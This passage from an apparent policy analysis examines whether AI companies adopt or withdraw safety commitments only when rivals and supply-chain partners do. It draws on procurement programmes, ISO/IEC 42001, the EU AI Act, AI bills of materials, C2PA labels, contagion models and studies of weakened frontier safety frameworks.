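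Amodei has a theory of why one example can be enough, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, each adopter adds to the pressure on its competitors, which gives the holdouts a reason to hurry.

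Dario Amodei is not a neutral source, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea that recruits' interest in safety practices leads competitors to adopt them. But he suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its competitors to race in both capabilities and safety. A competitor could copy Anthropic's system cards because recruits ask about them and still refuse to slow down because Anthropic is ahead.

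### Has a written condition ever decided anything?

Unconditional commitments have clearly affected decisions. Anthropic built its classifiers to meet a requirement in its own earlier policy that didn't depend on what rivals did. It activated the stronger protections although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them.

No public decision to delay or release a model, or to weaken a safeguard, appears to have depended on Anthropic's Appendix A or OpenAI's clause, the conditions that do mention rivals. The main documented effect of competitors on Anthropic's policy is the February 2026 revision, which was based on a forecast.

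Anthropic's promises about leading and about safe competitors may no longer be hypothetical, because it may now have a model that meets its own definition of highly capable. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, but doesn't specify which part. A little earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. This is close to Anthropic's definition, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best rate sustained without much help from AI.

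Anthropic's risk reports could then provide the missing evidence. If the company decides that the risk from models like its own is high across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other developers' models make the danger unavoidable, it must publish an analysis of those competitors and explain how they affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, both its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. A report showing that Anthropic declined to delay because one close competitor lacked safeguards would be direct evidence of a holdout's effect. If Anthropic instead cited unclear tests or security that nobody yet knows how to build, it would be hard to argue that rivals were the main reason safety standards spread slowly.

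## Do AI suppliers and buyers wait for one another?

AI suppliers and buyers mostly don't wait for one another. A safety requirement usually spreads between trading partners when one large customer writes it into a contract, and its suppliers comply whether or not anyone else has. The unanimity explanation fits better when a single missing contribution spoils the result, as with a complete list of an AI system's components or a label that every website has to preserve. Even then, some firms have gone ahead before their partners were ready.

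### Who depends on whom

With a chipmaker added, the earlier chain of cloud company, developer, software firm and hospital has five layers.

| Firm | What it supplies | What it may need from others to meet a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Processors | Records of where its parts came from |
| Cloud company | Computing power, and often access to other companies' models | Secure hardware, and documents about the models it hosts |
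| Model developer | A general-purpose model | Secure data centres, and the origins of its training data |
| Application builder | A product such as note-taking software | The model's test results, known limits and incident reports |
| Buyer | Nothing further down the chain | Evidence about the product and everything in it |

The hospital asks the software firm for evidence that the product is safe, the software firm asks the developer, and the answers come back down the chain. A software firm that can't finish its safety file without the developer's test results is waiting for the developer in the sense of the unanimity rule. But a developer that meets a standard because a customer insists on it isn't waiting for its other customers.

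Real supply chains are more complicated. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a builder who reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company, but may have none with the model's developer or with whoever supplied the data used to adapt it. Microsoft's Copilot can run on an OpenAI model, so a firm that builds on Copilot may have to ask Microsoft about a model that Microsoft didn't train. AI agents add more dependencies because they call on search engines and other web services while running. The operator of a web service may not know that a medical or financial system depends on it, and so would have no reason to prepare safety information for that system.

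### One demanding customer is enough

A buyer can pass on a safety requirement through a contract by making it a condition of doing business, which the supplier accepts to keep the sale. If the contract also includes a flow-down clause, the supplier must put matching terms in its subcontracts, and the requirement moves up another layer of the supply chain. The buyer doesn't need the agreement of its competitors or of the supplier's other customers at any step.

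Microsoft runs a programme of this kind. According to its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every enrolled supplier must declare each year, within 90 days, that it complies with Microsoft's data protection requirements. The programme's staff can't extend the deadline. Microsoft's purchasing software then checks whether the supplier's status is green or red, and a supplier in red can't receive new orders covered by the programme.

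Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 13 extra requirements, known as Section K, that apply only to suppliers whose services involve AI systems. They include a risk assessment, incident notification, continued monitoring and a ban on certain uses of AI. To prove compliance, these suppliers must either pay an independent assessor to check them against Section K or submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An assessor's letter counts only if the supplier has already fixed every problem.

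The programme also reaches companies that Microsoft doesn't deal with directly. The consultancy RSM's *DPR Version 11 went live!* reports that since 2025 suppliers have had to sign, with their subcontractors, agreements that match Microsoft's data protection standards. If each layer took the full 90 days, a requirement could pass through three layers in nine months.

A supplier in this position has a threshold of one, because one sufficiently important customer is enough to make it adopt a standard. Suppose a supplier has ten customers, and each independently has a 10% chance of demanding the standard. The chance that at least one of them demands it is 65%. If the supplier instead waited until all ten had adopted the standard, its chance of adopting would be one in ten billion. Contracts therefore reverse one of the unanimity rule's main predictions, since the suppliers with the most customers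 should adopt first rather than last.

One drawback of relying on a single buyer is that it can lower its demands as easily as it raised them. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide by a firm that carries out these assessments, notes that the March 2026 version of Microsoft's requirements extended independent checks to suppliers that deploy AI as well as those that make it. But that version also dropped a requirement for red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own system before deployment to find weaknesses. Schellman describes most of the other changes as merging or refining existing rules.

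Suppliers with enough bargaining power may also be able to negotiate exemptions. In an earlier English version, Microsoft's requirements override an ordinary contract unless the supplier can identify a clause that takes precedence. A small software firm is unlikely to obtain such a clause, but a leading model developer might. Procurement rules therefore probably work best on companies that need the buyer more than the buyer needs them, and it is not clear that this describes the developers of the most capable models.

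### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards before it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard and explains that certification is voluntary and usually lasts three years, with annual audits. The certificate covers a company's management system and doesn't show that any particular model is safe, so two certified developers could still take very different risks.

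Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the annual survey, gives totals for sixteen other standards but not for this one. It shows 1,474,118 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001, 676,232 for the environmental standard ISO 14001, and 96,709 for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption of the AI standard thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

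The few known dates give little sign that AI suppliers and buyers wait for one another. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced certification for four of its AI services in November 2024, before any other major cloud provider. Anthropic, which uses Amazon's cloud, announced its own certification in January 2025. Two months is a very short time to set up a management system and have it audited, so Anthropic had probably started work before Amazon finished, even though the announcements came in the order we would expect if developers waited for their cloud providers.

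A shortage of auditors could also slow certification, even if no company were waiting for a partner. ISO (2025) didn't publish its specific requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems until July 2025, 19 months after the standard itself. Some certifiers had already started without these requirements, as Amazon's certificate shows.

Older standards provide better evidence about how much companies wait for trading partners. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested the common account that European companies adopted the ISO 9000 quality standards first, exporters elsewhere followed so they could sell to them, and those exporters then asked their own suppliers to do the same. Data on more than 5,000 firms in nine countries supported the idea that the standards had spread across borders through supply chains.

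A second study, Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), suggests that the importance of trade depends on the standard. It modelled certification in 56 countries over nine years. For ISO 9000, adoption in one country was linked mainly to adoption in its neighbours and trading partners. For the environmental family, ISO 14000, geography and cultural similarity mattered more than trade. This may be because customers benefit directly from more reliable parts but gain much less from a supplier's cleaner factory. AI safety requirements could resemble either standard. A hospital benefits from accurate software and prompt incident reports, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether a developer has guarded against a catastrophe that would mostly affect other people.

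Neither study estimated individual firms' thresholds, but it is very unlikely that firms waited for all their trading partners to adopt ISO 9001. The 1.47 million certificates cover only a small fraction of the world's businesses, so nearly every certified company must buy from or sell to some that aren't certified. An exporter that sought a certificate to win one European customer had a threshold closer to one trading partner than to all of them.

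### Europe's written agreements

European law comes closer to requiring unanimity. Under Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as certain medical or hiring tools, must have a written agreement with each third party whose AI tools, services, components or processes it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. Schnurr notes an exemption for suppliers of free and open-source products, although general-purpose AI models don't qualify.

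A builder with five covered suppliers therefore needs five agreements. If four sign and one refuses, the builder can't fully comply while it uses the fifth's component. The supplier doesn't depend on the builder in the same way, because it can go on selling to everyone else. Schnurr also warns that suppliers might stop offering their products for high-risk uses if the duties seem uncertain or excessive, in which case the law itself would create holdouts.

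No record exists yet of how often suppliers and buyers wait for one another, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Once the rules apply, product launches could test the unanimity hypothesis unusually clearly. If builders repeatedly had everything ready except one supplier's signature, and launched soon after receiving it, that would support the hypothesis. If most suppliers signed standard terms, there would be little waiting to explain. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office draft voluntary model terms, which would make widespread use of standard terms more likely.

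### Component lists with missing entries

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, records what went into an AI system, including its software, models and datasets. When someone discovers that a dataset has been tampered with, a company with an AIBOM can quickly check whether it is affected. The record is complete only if every supplier discloses its part, and those suppliers may depend on information from their own suppliers. In theory, this makes AIBOMs one of the best candidates for a unanimity rule in the AI industry.

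Companies don't yet agree on what the list should contain. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) observe that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have proposed 48 "minimum elements" but say they are not mandatory. Without an agreed minimum, customers find it hard to ask for useful information, and the makers of software tools don't know what to build. But without demand from customers, a working group on the contents could drag on or fail to attract the companies it needs, so suppliers and buyers are left waiting for each other.

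To break the loop, the memo proposes that buyers and regulators begin by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it, which doesn't depend on a common format. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, cloud companies, customers and others would agree on the minimum contents of a shareable list. The memo's model legislation allows 540 days to finalise those contents and another 180 days to change the rules for government contracts. Even if everything went to plan, almost two years would pass before those rules required an AIBOM, and much of that time would be spent drafting rather than waiting for a reluctant firm.

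Some companies aren't waiting for the working group. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AIBOMs internally already, possibly because it expects government requirements, and several companies sell tools or services for making them. Expected demand has been enough for these firms to act, which the pure unanimity rule can't represent.

Under the memo's proposal, a single holdout would also have much less power to stop others from adopting the practice. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models often come with the least information about their origins. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields for this information on the form and have the supplier record each gap as a "known unknown". A software firm could then publish a valid, though less useful, list even if its model's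 developer refused to say where the data came from.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) show how large the gaps would be in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and used an open-source tool to generate a component list for each from its public page. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. The part covering a model's data, limitations, ethical considerations and similar details averaged 20%.

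Suppliers' secrecy can't explain all of this. About 39% of the lists named a dataset, but only about 25% gave hyperparameters, the settings used to train a model. Whoever trained the model would normally know those settings without asking anyone. If missing information from suppliers were the main obstacle, we would expect publishers to fill in the fields they could complete alone. They didn't, so low effort or weak demand seems a more likely explanation.

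The researchers generated the lists themselves, so the scores measure what publishers disclose, not how many of them have adopted AIBOMs. Some gaps may also come from the tool. Almost every model received exactly 40% for general metadata, which would be unlikely if the score depended mainly on what nearly 100,000 different publishers had written.

### Labels that any platform can remove

Content provenance labels have a similar weakness. Under a standard called C2PA, the software that makes or edits a picture attaches a signed record of where the picture came from and how it was changed. The picture may pass through an editing program, a messaging app and a social network before it reaches a viewer. If any of them discards the record, the viewer gets a picture without a label.

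The chance that a label survives is the product of each service's chance of preserving it, as in the unanimity rule. If each of four services independently preserves 80% of labels, only 41% get through all four. Raising one service from 80% to 100% increases the share that survives to 51%, so one company can do little to fix the problem unless the others are already reliable.

A Washington Post test in October 2025 suggests that social networks were far from reliable at telling viewers when a video was AI-generated. Journalists made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description, where people had to look for it. The test used only one video, but viewers on the other seven platforms would have got no benefit from the record that OpenAI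 had correctly attached.

The label's usefulness therefore depends on every service along the way, but OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in February 2024 even though it acknowledged at the time that most social media platforms removed such data. Attaching a label takes little effort, and the label helps wherever it survives. It may also have improved OpenAI's reputation with governments that were asking for labels. A company can therefore adopt a practice before others cooperate, even if the practice needs everyone's cooperation to work well.

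The platforms' own reasons are harder to establish. They might be waiting until more cameras and AI tools produce labels, so that viewers can learn something from a missing label. They might also prefer not to advertise how much of what they show is artificial. From January 2027, a California law, AB 853, will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, which should help distinguish these explanations. If camera makers and editing companies that had held back then quickly add labels, they were probably waiting for the platforms. If they don't, something else is stopping them.

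### When one firm's duty lets another relax

One firm's adoption of a safety standard can encourage its partners to adopt it, have no effect on them, or discourage them. For example, a model developer may decide to do less safety work itself if it knows its customers must make their products safe.

*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), written by one of the researchers who studied this effect, compares it to food inspection. If the law made restaurants check every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own quality controls. The underlying study, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

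Their model has a developer and an application builder who work one after the other. In its simplest version, the developer raises the product's safety to some level $\beta_0$, and the builder then raises it to $\beta_1$. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. If revenue equals $\beta_1$ and each company gets half, their profits are

$$U_{\text{developer}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-\beta_0^2,\qquad U_{\text{builder}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2.$$

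The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. The table gives the outcome under three sets of rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

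A minimum of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the product would have reached without a rule, makes the product slightly less safe. The minimum assures the developer that the builder will do the work, so the developer stops contributing and earns more, while the builder does nearly twice as much for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum has this effect in every game of this simple type, provided that both companies receive part of the revenue.

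In the third row, where both companies have duties, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. Neither would have made the extra effort by itself, because each benefits when the other does the expensive work. The rule makes their promises to each other believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Here, the builder's compliance lets the developer withdraw, whereas the unanimity rule assumes that an additional adopter can never make another firm less likely to adopt. If such withdrawals were common, persuading firms one at a time could achieve less than the number of adopters would suggest.

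It is unknown how often this happens. The result is a theorem about a model, and the co-author's article stresses that the result doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. A rule can backfire only if it is weak, because a minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway can't reduce safety. The model also assumes that the builder can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. That is plausible for errors in medical notes, which the software firm can test for, but the firm can't do much about stolen model weights or a dangerous ability that it doesn't know the AI has.

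For now, the European postponement has produced the reverse of the arrangement Laufer and colleagues warn about. The AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, while builders of high-risk systems have until at least December 2027 to comply. In one of the researchers' examples, with one developer and three builders, regulating only the developer made all three products slightly safer. A better test will come when the builders' duties begin. Developers' published test results should then show whether they have started leaving more of the checking to their customers.

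## What changes when adoption comes in degrees and can be withdrawn?

When a safety requirement can be adopted in degrees, the unanimity rule lets easy steps spread widely while demanding ones stall. Published scores of AI companies show that pattern, but the leaders are too far ahead for every company to be matching the weakest one. If companies can also withdraw, one permanent holdout can undo adoption across an industry. AI developers have weakened many of their commitments since 2024, though the timing gives little sign that the retreat spread from one company to another.

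### Rising to the lowest partner

Imagine a scale with four levels. A firm at level 0 does nothing, a firm at level 1 publishes a safety framework, a firm at level 2 also publishes its test results, and a firm at level 3 also lets outside auditors check them. The unanimity rule extends naturally to this scale: a firm rises to the lowest level among the firms it waits for, and it never falls. If $x_i(t)$ is now the level of firm $i$ in round $t$, then

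$$x_i(t+1)=\max\Big\{x_i(t),\ \min_{j\in N_i}x_j(t)\Big\}.$$

With only levels 0 and 1, this is the original rule, because the lowest of several zeros and ones equals their product.

In an example with three firms, Firm A starts at level 3 and waits for nobody. Firm B starts at level 0 and waits for A and C. Firm C starts at level 1 and waits for B. In the first round, B rises to level 1, the lower of its two partners' levels. Nothing changes after that, because neither B nor C will go above the other. The firms end at levels 3, 1 and 1.

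Applying the yes-or-no rule separately at each level gives the same result, because the lowest of a firm's partners has reached a level exactly when all of them have. For example, a firm rises to level 2 only when every firm it waits for has reached level 2. At level 1, A and C are seed firms and B joins them. At levels 2 and 3, A is the only seed, and B and C wait for each other indefinitely.

In a large random network where each firm waits for two others, the critical seed share is 50% at every level. But fewer firms will start at the demanding levels, so the outcomes can differ enormously:

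| Level | Firms that start there or higher | Firms that end there or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 82% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% |

Firms may also wait for more partners before adopting the higher levels, as Anthropic may before a costly delay. Giving each level its own network of ties would allow for this, and would make adoption even more likely to stall at the higher levels.

### Averages and enthusiasts

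Firms might instead rise to the average level of their partners. Suppose B and C do this and never fall. B reaches level 2 in the first round, C reaches it in the second, B reaches 2.5 in the third, and both gradually approach level 3. A's high standard now raises the others' levels, whereas under the lowest-partner rule it made no difference beyond level 1. A laggard also holds its partners back less. If a firm has nine partners at level 3 and one at level 0, their average is 2.7 but their lowest level is 0.

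Melnik, Ward and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-Stage Complex Contagions*, gave enthusiastic adopters extra influence. Their nodes can be inactive, active or hyper-active, and never become less active. If a node has $k$ neighbours, of whom $m_1$ are at least active and $m_2$ are hyper-active, the pressure on it is

$$P=\frac{m_1+\beta m_2}{k},$$

where $\beta$ is the bonus for hyper-active neighbours. The node becomes active when $P$ reaches one threshold and hyper-active when it reaches a second threshold, which is at least as high.

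A simulation of this used the Facebook friendships of students at the University of Oklahoma, with thresholds of 15% and 30% and about 2% of the students active at the start. Adoption stayed low when hyper-active students had the same influence as ordinary adopters, but spread across the network when they had one and a half times as much.

Extra influence can even meet a threshold of 100% when one partner holds out. Suppose a firm has four partners: one holdout, one ordinary adopter and two enthusiasts who each count one and a half times. The pressure is $(3+0.5\times2)/4=1$, so the firm adopts. Whether that could happen in AI depends on why companies wait. A developer that loses recruits to more responsible competitors might respond strongly to one outstanding example, but one that fears being overtaken by a reckless competitor is not reassured by how careful the others are.

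Melnik and his co-authors also found that adoption can pause and then resume. In a network where half the nodes had 4 ties and half had 24, the less connected half adopted first. Some of them later became hyper-active and slowly drew in the other half, until a second cascade reached everyone. Under the pure unanimity rule, one round without a new adopter ends the cascade. A new wave of safety frameworks after the long standstill of 2025 would therefore fit a multi-stage model better, unless something outside the network, such as a law, prompted it. *Multi-Stage Complex Contagions in Random Multiplex Networks* (2018) extended the model to several overlapping networks, which would suit companies that are both competitors and trading partners.

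### What the scores show

The most detailed scores for safety frameworks come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance, one of the assessment's four parts, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

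Nine of the twelve companies scored at least twice as high as Cohere. If all twelve had watched one another and none had gone beyond the lowest, they would all have scored about the same. Strict matching on each requirement would have produced even lower scores, since a company that copied the weakest result in each of the four parts would have scored only 6%.

A defender could reply that the rule lets a firm start above its partners. That is true, but then each company's own reasons account for almost all of the differences, and waiting for very little. It is more plausible that companies wait only for a few close competitors, or that they wait on some requirements and not on others. The scores for individual practices show how uneven adoption is:

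| Practice | Scores among the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | Ten scored 50% or more |
| Executive in charge of risk | Anthropic 75%, three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Management committee for risk | G42 90%, Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at 0% |
| Process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Three at 10% or less, nine at 0% |

The level-by-level rule predicts roughly this pattern, with one practice used by nearly every company and others by only one. Cost doesn't explain all of it, because appointing an executive or a committee is cheap for companies of this size. But it is hard to see why a company would need its competitors to appoint a risk officer first. The gap between the best practice and the median was also widest in governance, at 75% against 20%, although banks and nuclear operators have used such arrangements for decades.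 Reluctance to give anyone the power to stop a release seems a better explanation than waiting for competitors.

The leading developers weren't always the ones to copy, either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside this group may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

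Compliance with the White House commitments of 2023 was just as uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government under the study's definition. The average for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds.)

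The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may be following a standard set within their own group, which would fit either averaging or a local version of the lowest-partner rule. But they are also mostly the largest developers, with more staff to write the documents the study counted.

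Companies can promise a safety measure in writing while giving little public evidence that they have acted on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, more than include capability thresholds. The two studies cover different companies, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Still, a company at level 2 on paper may be at level 0 in practice, and competitors may not know which level to match.

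In newer grades, the leading developers remain above the lowest level. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety frameworks. By the July 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic had risen to B−, OpenAI had stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind had slipped to C, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it gave up its unilateral promise to pause, so a rising overall grade can hide the loss of an important commitment.

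### When firms can withdraw

Until now, every firm that adopted has stayed adopted. Suppose instead that each firm has a floor, a level it will keep whatever others do, and that above this floor it moves up or down with the lowest of the firms it waits for. If $f_i$ is the floor of firm $i$, then

$$x_i(t+1)=\max\Big\{f_i,\ \min_{j\in N_i}x_j(t)\Big\}.$$

The formula no longer includes the firm's current level, so past adoption no longer keeps that level from falling. A firm with a floor of 0 has made no unconditional commitment.

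Baste, Ehard and Rautenbach, in *Non-monotone target sets for threshold values*, studied reversible adoption on networks of mutual ties. If two partners each adopt only when all their partners do, and one is out in some round, the other will be out in the next, the first will be out in the round after that, and so on forever. Everyone can therefore end up adopting only if both of them, and all their other partners, start as adopters. Marcilon and Silva (2025), in *Parameterized complexity of the f-Critical Set problem*, similarly note that when nodes switch sides whenever at least one neighbour disagrees with them, everyone ends up adopting only if everyone had adopted at the start.

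In the imaginary industry of two cloud suppliers, four developers and six buyers, one buyer's withdrawal can lead every other firm to withdraw. Suppose all ties are mutual, all twelve firms have adopted the standard, and none has an unconditional commitment to it. One buyer then drops the standard permanently. Its two developers withdraw in the first round, both cloud suppliers and four more buyers in the second, the other two developers in the third, and the last buyer in the fourth. If firms could not withdraw, the other eleven would all have kept the standard.

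Withdrawal spreads one tie per round, and only firms with unconditional commitments stop it. If both of the buyer's developers have such commitments, no one else withdraws. If only one does, withdrawal spreads through the other developer until the committed one is the only adopter left of the twelve.

In a large random network of one-way ties, a retreat stops only if enough firms have unconditional commitments. The required share is $1-1/m$, the same as the critical seed share for spreading the practice. A firm that leaves has on average $m$ others waiting for it, and the retreat dies out only if, on average, fewer than one of them is free to follow. When each firm waits for two others, half of all firms must have unconditional commitments. If 60% have them and 1% of firms leave permanently, adoption settles at about 96%. If only 30% have them, the same 1% eventually brings adoption down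 to 42%.

The collapse begins slowly, unlike adoption under the pure rule. In the second case, adoption is still 86% after five rounds but falls to 57% after ten, so a slow start does not prove that an industry can withstand a few defections.

With 30% unconditional commitments and no permanent holdouts, the industry could stay at either 43% or 100% adoption, depending on where it started. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Double transitions and hysteresis in heterogeneous contagion processes* (2021) studies it in a less strict model, where a node remains an adopter as long as it has enough contact with other adopters.

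### Have AI companies followed one another down?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best record of withdrawals. It compares twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it into a companion document or a list of recommendations. The 230 include 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Excluding those from both counts lowers the share to 70%. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from Claude models.

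The table gives the main cases. "Weakened" includes commitments that companies removed or moved.

| Date | Company | Weakened | Strengthened | Example of a weaker commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | 47 | 10 | A promise to pause became a promise to reduce the interim risk promptly |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 30 | 2 | Access for outside researchers and governments became discretionary |
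| August 2025 | xAI | 17 | 10 | The commitment to outside testing of safeguards disappeared |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 17 | 7 | A threshold for faster AI research lost its example of a doubling in speed |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | 9 | 4 | Reviews of the framework went from every six months to every twelve |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 56 | 4 | The unilateral promise to pause disappeared |
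| April 2026 | Meta | 11 | 13 | "Do not release" became "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| June 2026 | xAI | 24 | 10 | A general test of acceptable risk replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty |
| July 2026 | Naver | 11 | 4 | A goal of quarterly evaluations disappeared |

Some of this looks like companies following one another. According to Stelling and colleagues, five months after OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta softened its rule on high-risk models two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

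But with nine such revisions in 21 months, almost any of them would have come within six months of another company's. Google DeepMind also revised its framework in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's retreat, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six. Five companies, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia, had published no revised version. If all twelve companies had been watching one another and were ready to retreat when any one did, they would all have retreated in a single round.

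If any retreat spread from one developer to another, it was most likely the retreat from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited conditions about competitors. These four compete closely, so each had reason to watch the others. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the changes Zhu quotes from Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks support the finding for those two companies.

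Even for pauses, strict unanimity doesn't fit the dates. Anthropic kept some form of its promise to pause from September 2023 to February 2026, though DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never published a framework or promised to pause. If Anthropic had been willing to keep its promise only while every other developer had one, it would have had to withdraw it almost immediately. Either these companies weren't among the rivals it was watching, or one holdout wasn't enough to make it withdraw.

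To tell whether retreat is spreading, researchers would need to follow one promise at a time. If retreat spreads by the unanimity rule, every company after the first should withdraw only after at least one rival it watches has stopped keeping the promise. The others should also return to the promise if the last holdout adopts it. A company that weakens a promise because the first draft was unworkable would have no reason to return.

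Legal risk gives companies another reason to weaken their frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so a vaguer promise is safer. But the timing of the changes only weakly supports this explanation. Zhu found that 78% of the changes to existing commitments were for the worse before the law took effect in January 2026, and 72% afterwards. Companies could have been preparing for the law before it took effect, but many of the changes came well before it passed.

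Competitors can respond to a retreat only if they notice it. Under Zhu's stricter standard, a reader of the companies' own announcements and change lists could not have identified 64% of the significant changes, including new commitments. Under a more lenient standard, which requires only a mention of the general kind of commitment, the reader could not have identified 30%. Weakened commitments were harder to identify than strengthened ones under the stricter standard (70% could not have been identified, compared with 52%), but the rates were similar under the lenient one.

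OpenAI left the change to outside access off its list of twelve changes. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities in the same revision that removed the example of a doubling in speed. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number, narrowing it to cover only models that would exceed the frontier, not those that would merely match it. A competitor that relied on announcements could easily have missed all three changes, but one that compared the documents would have found them. These omissions are also slight evidence against the idea that companies were reacting to each other, since a competitor's retreat would have been a convenient reason to give in public.

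Companies also added commitments while weakening others. Zhu counted 173 new ones, 57 of them in Meta's revision of April 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers' updates in 2025 added sections on manipulation, on models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and on models that copy themselves. A single permanent holdout that led every other company to weaken its commitments could not produce this mixture, unless companies were watching different rivals for different requirements.

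## What changes when firms can choose their partners?

A firm that can drop a holdout doesn't have to persuade it, so one reluctant partner no longer stops everyone else. In a large random network where each firm waits for two others, the critical seed share falls from 50% to zero if half of the firms can do this. But firms that dislike a standard can also leave, and an industry may then split into adopters and non-adopters. Powerful buyers can also oppose a standard by dropping suppliers that follow it. In 2026, the US defence department cut off Anthropic because the company insisted on two restrictions on how the department used its models.

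### One cut tie

Suppose someone asks five firms to adopt the same rules for reporting security incidents. A developer waits for both its cloud company and its data supplier, a software firm waits for the developer, and a hospital waits for the software firm. The cloud company adopts at the start, but the data supplier refuses. The developer therefore can't adopt, and neither can the software firm or the hospital, so only one of the five firms adopts.

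The developer then cancels its contract with the data supplier. The developer now waits only for the cloud company, so it adopts in the next round, followed by the software firm and then the hospital. Cutting one tie is enough to bring the number of adopters to four of the five firms. The data supplier still refuses to adopt, and no one has tried to persuade it.

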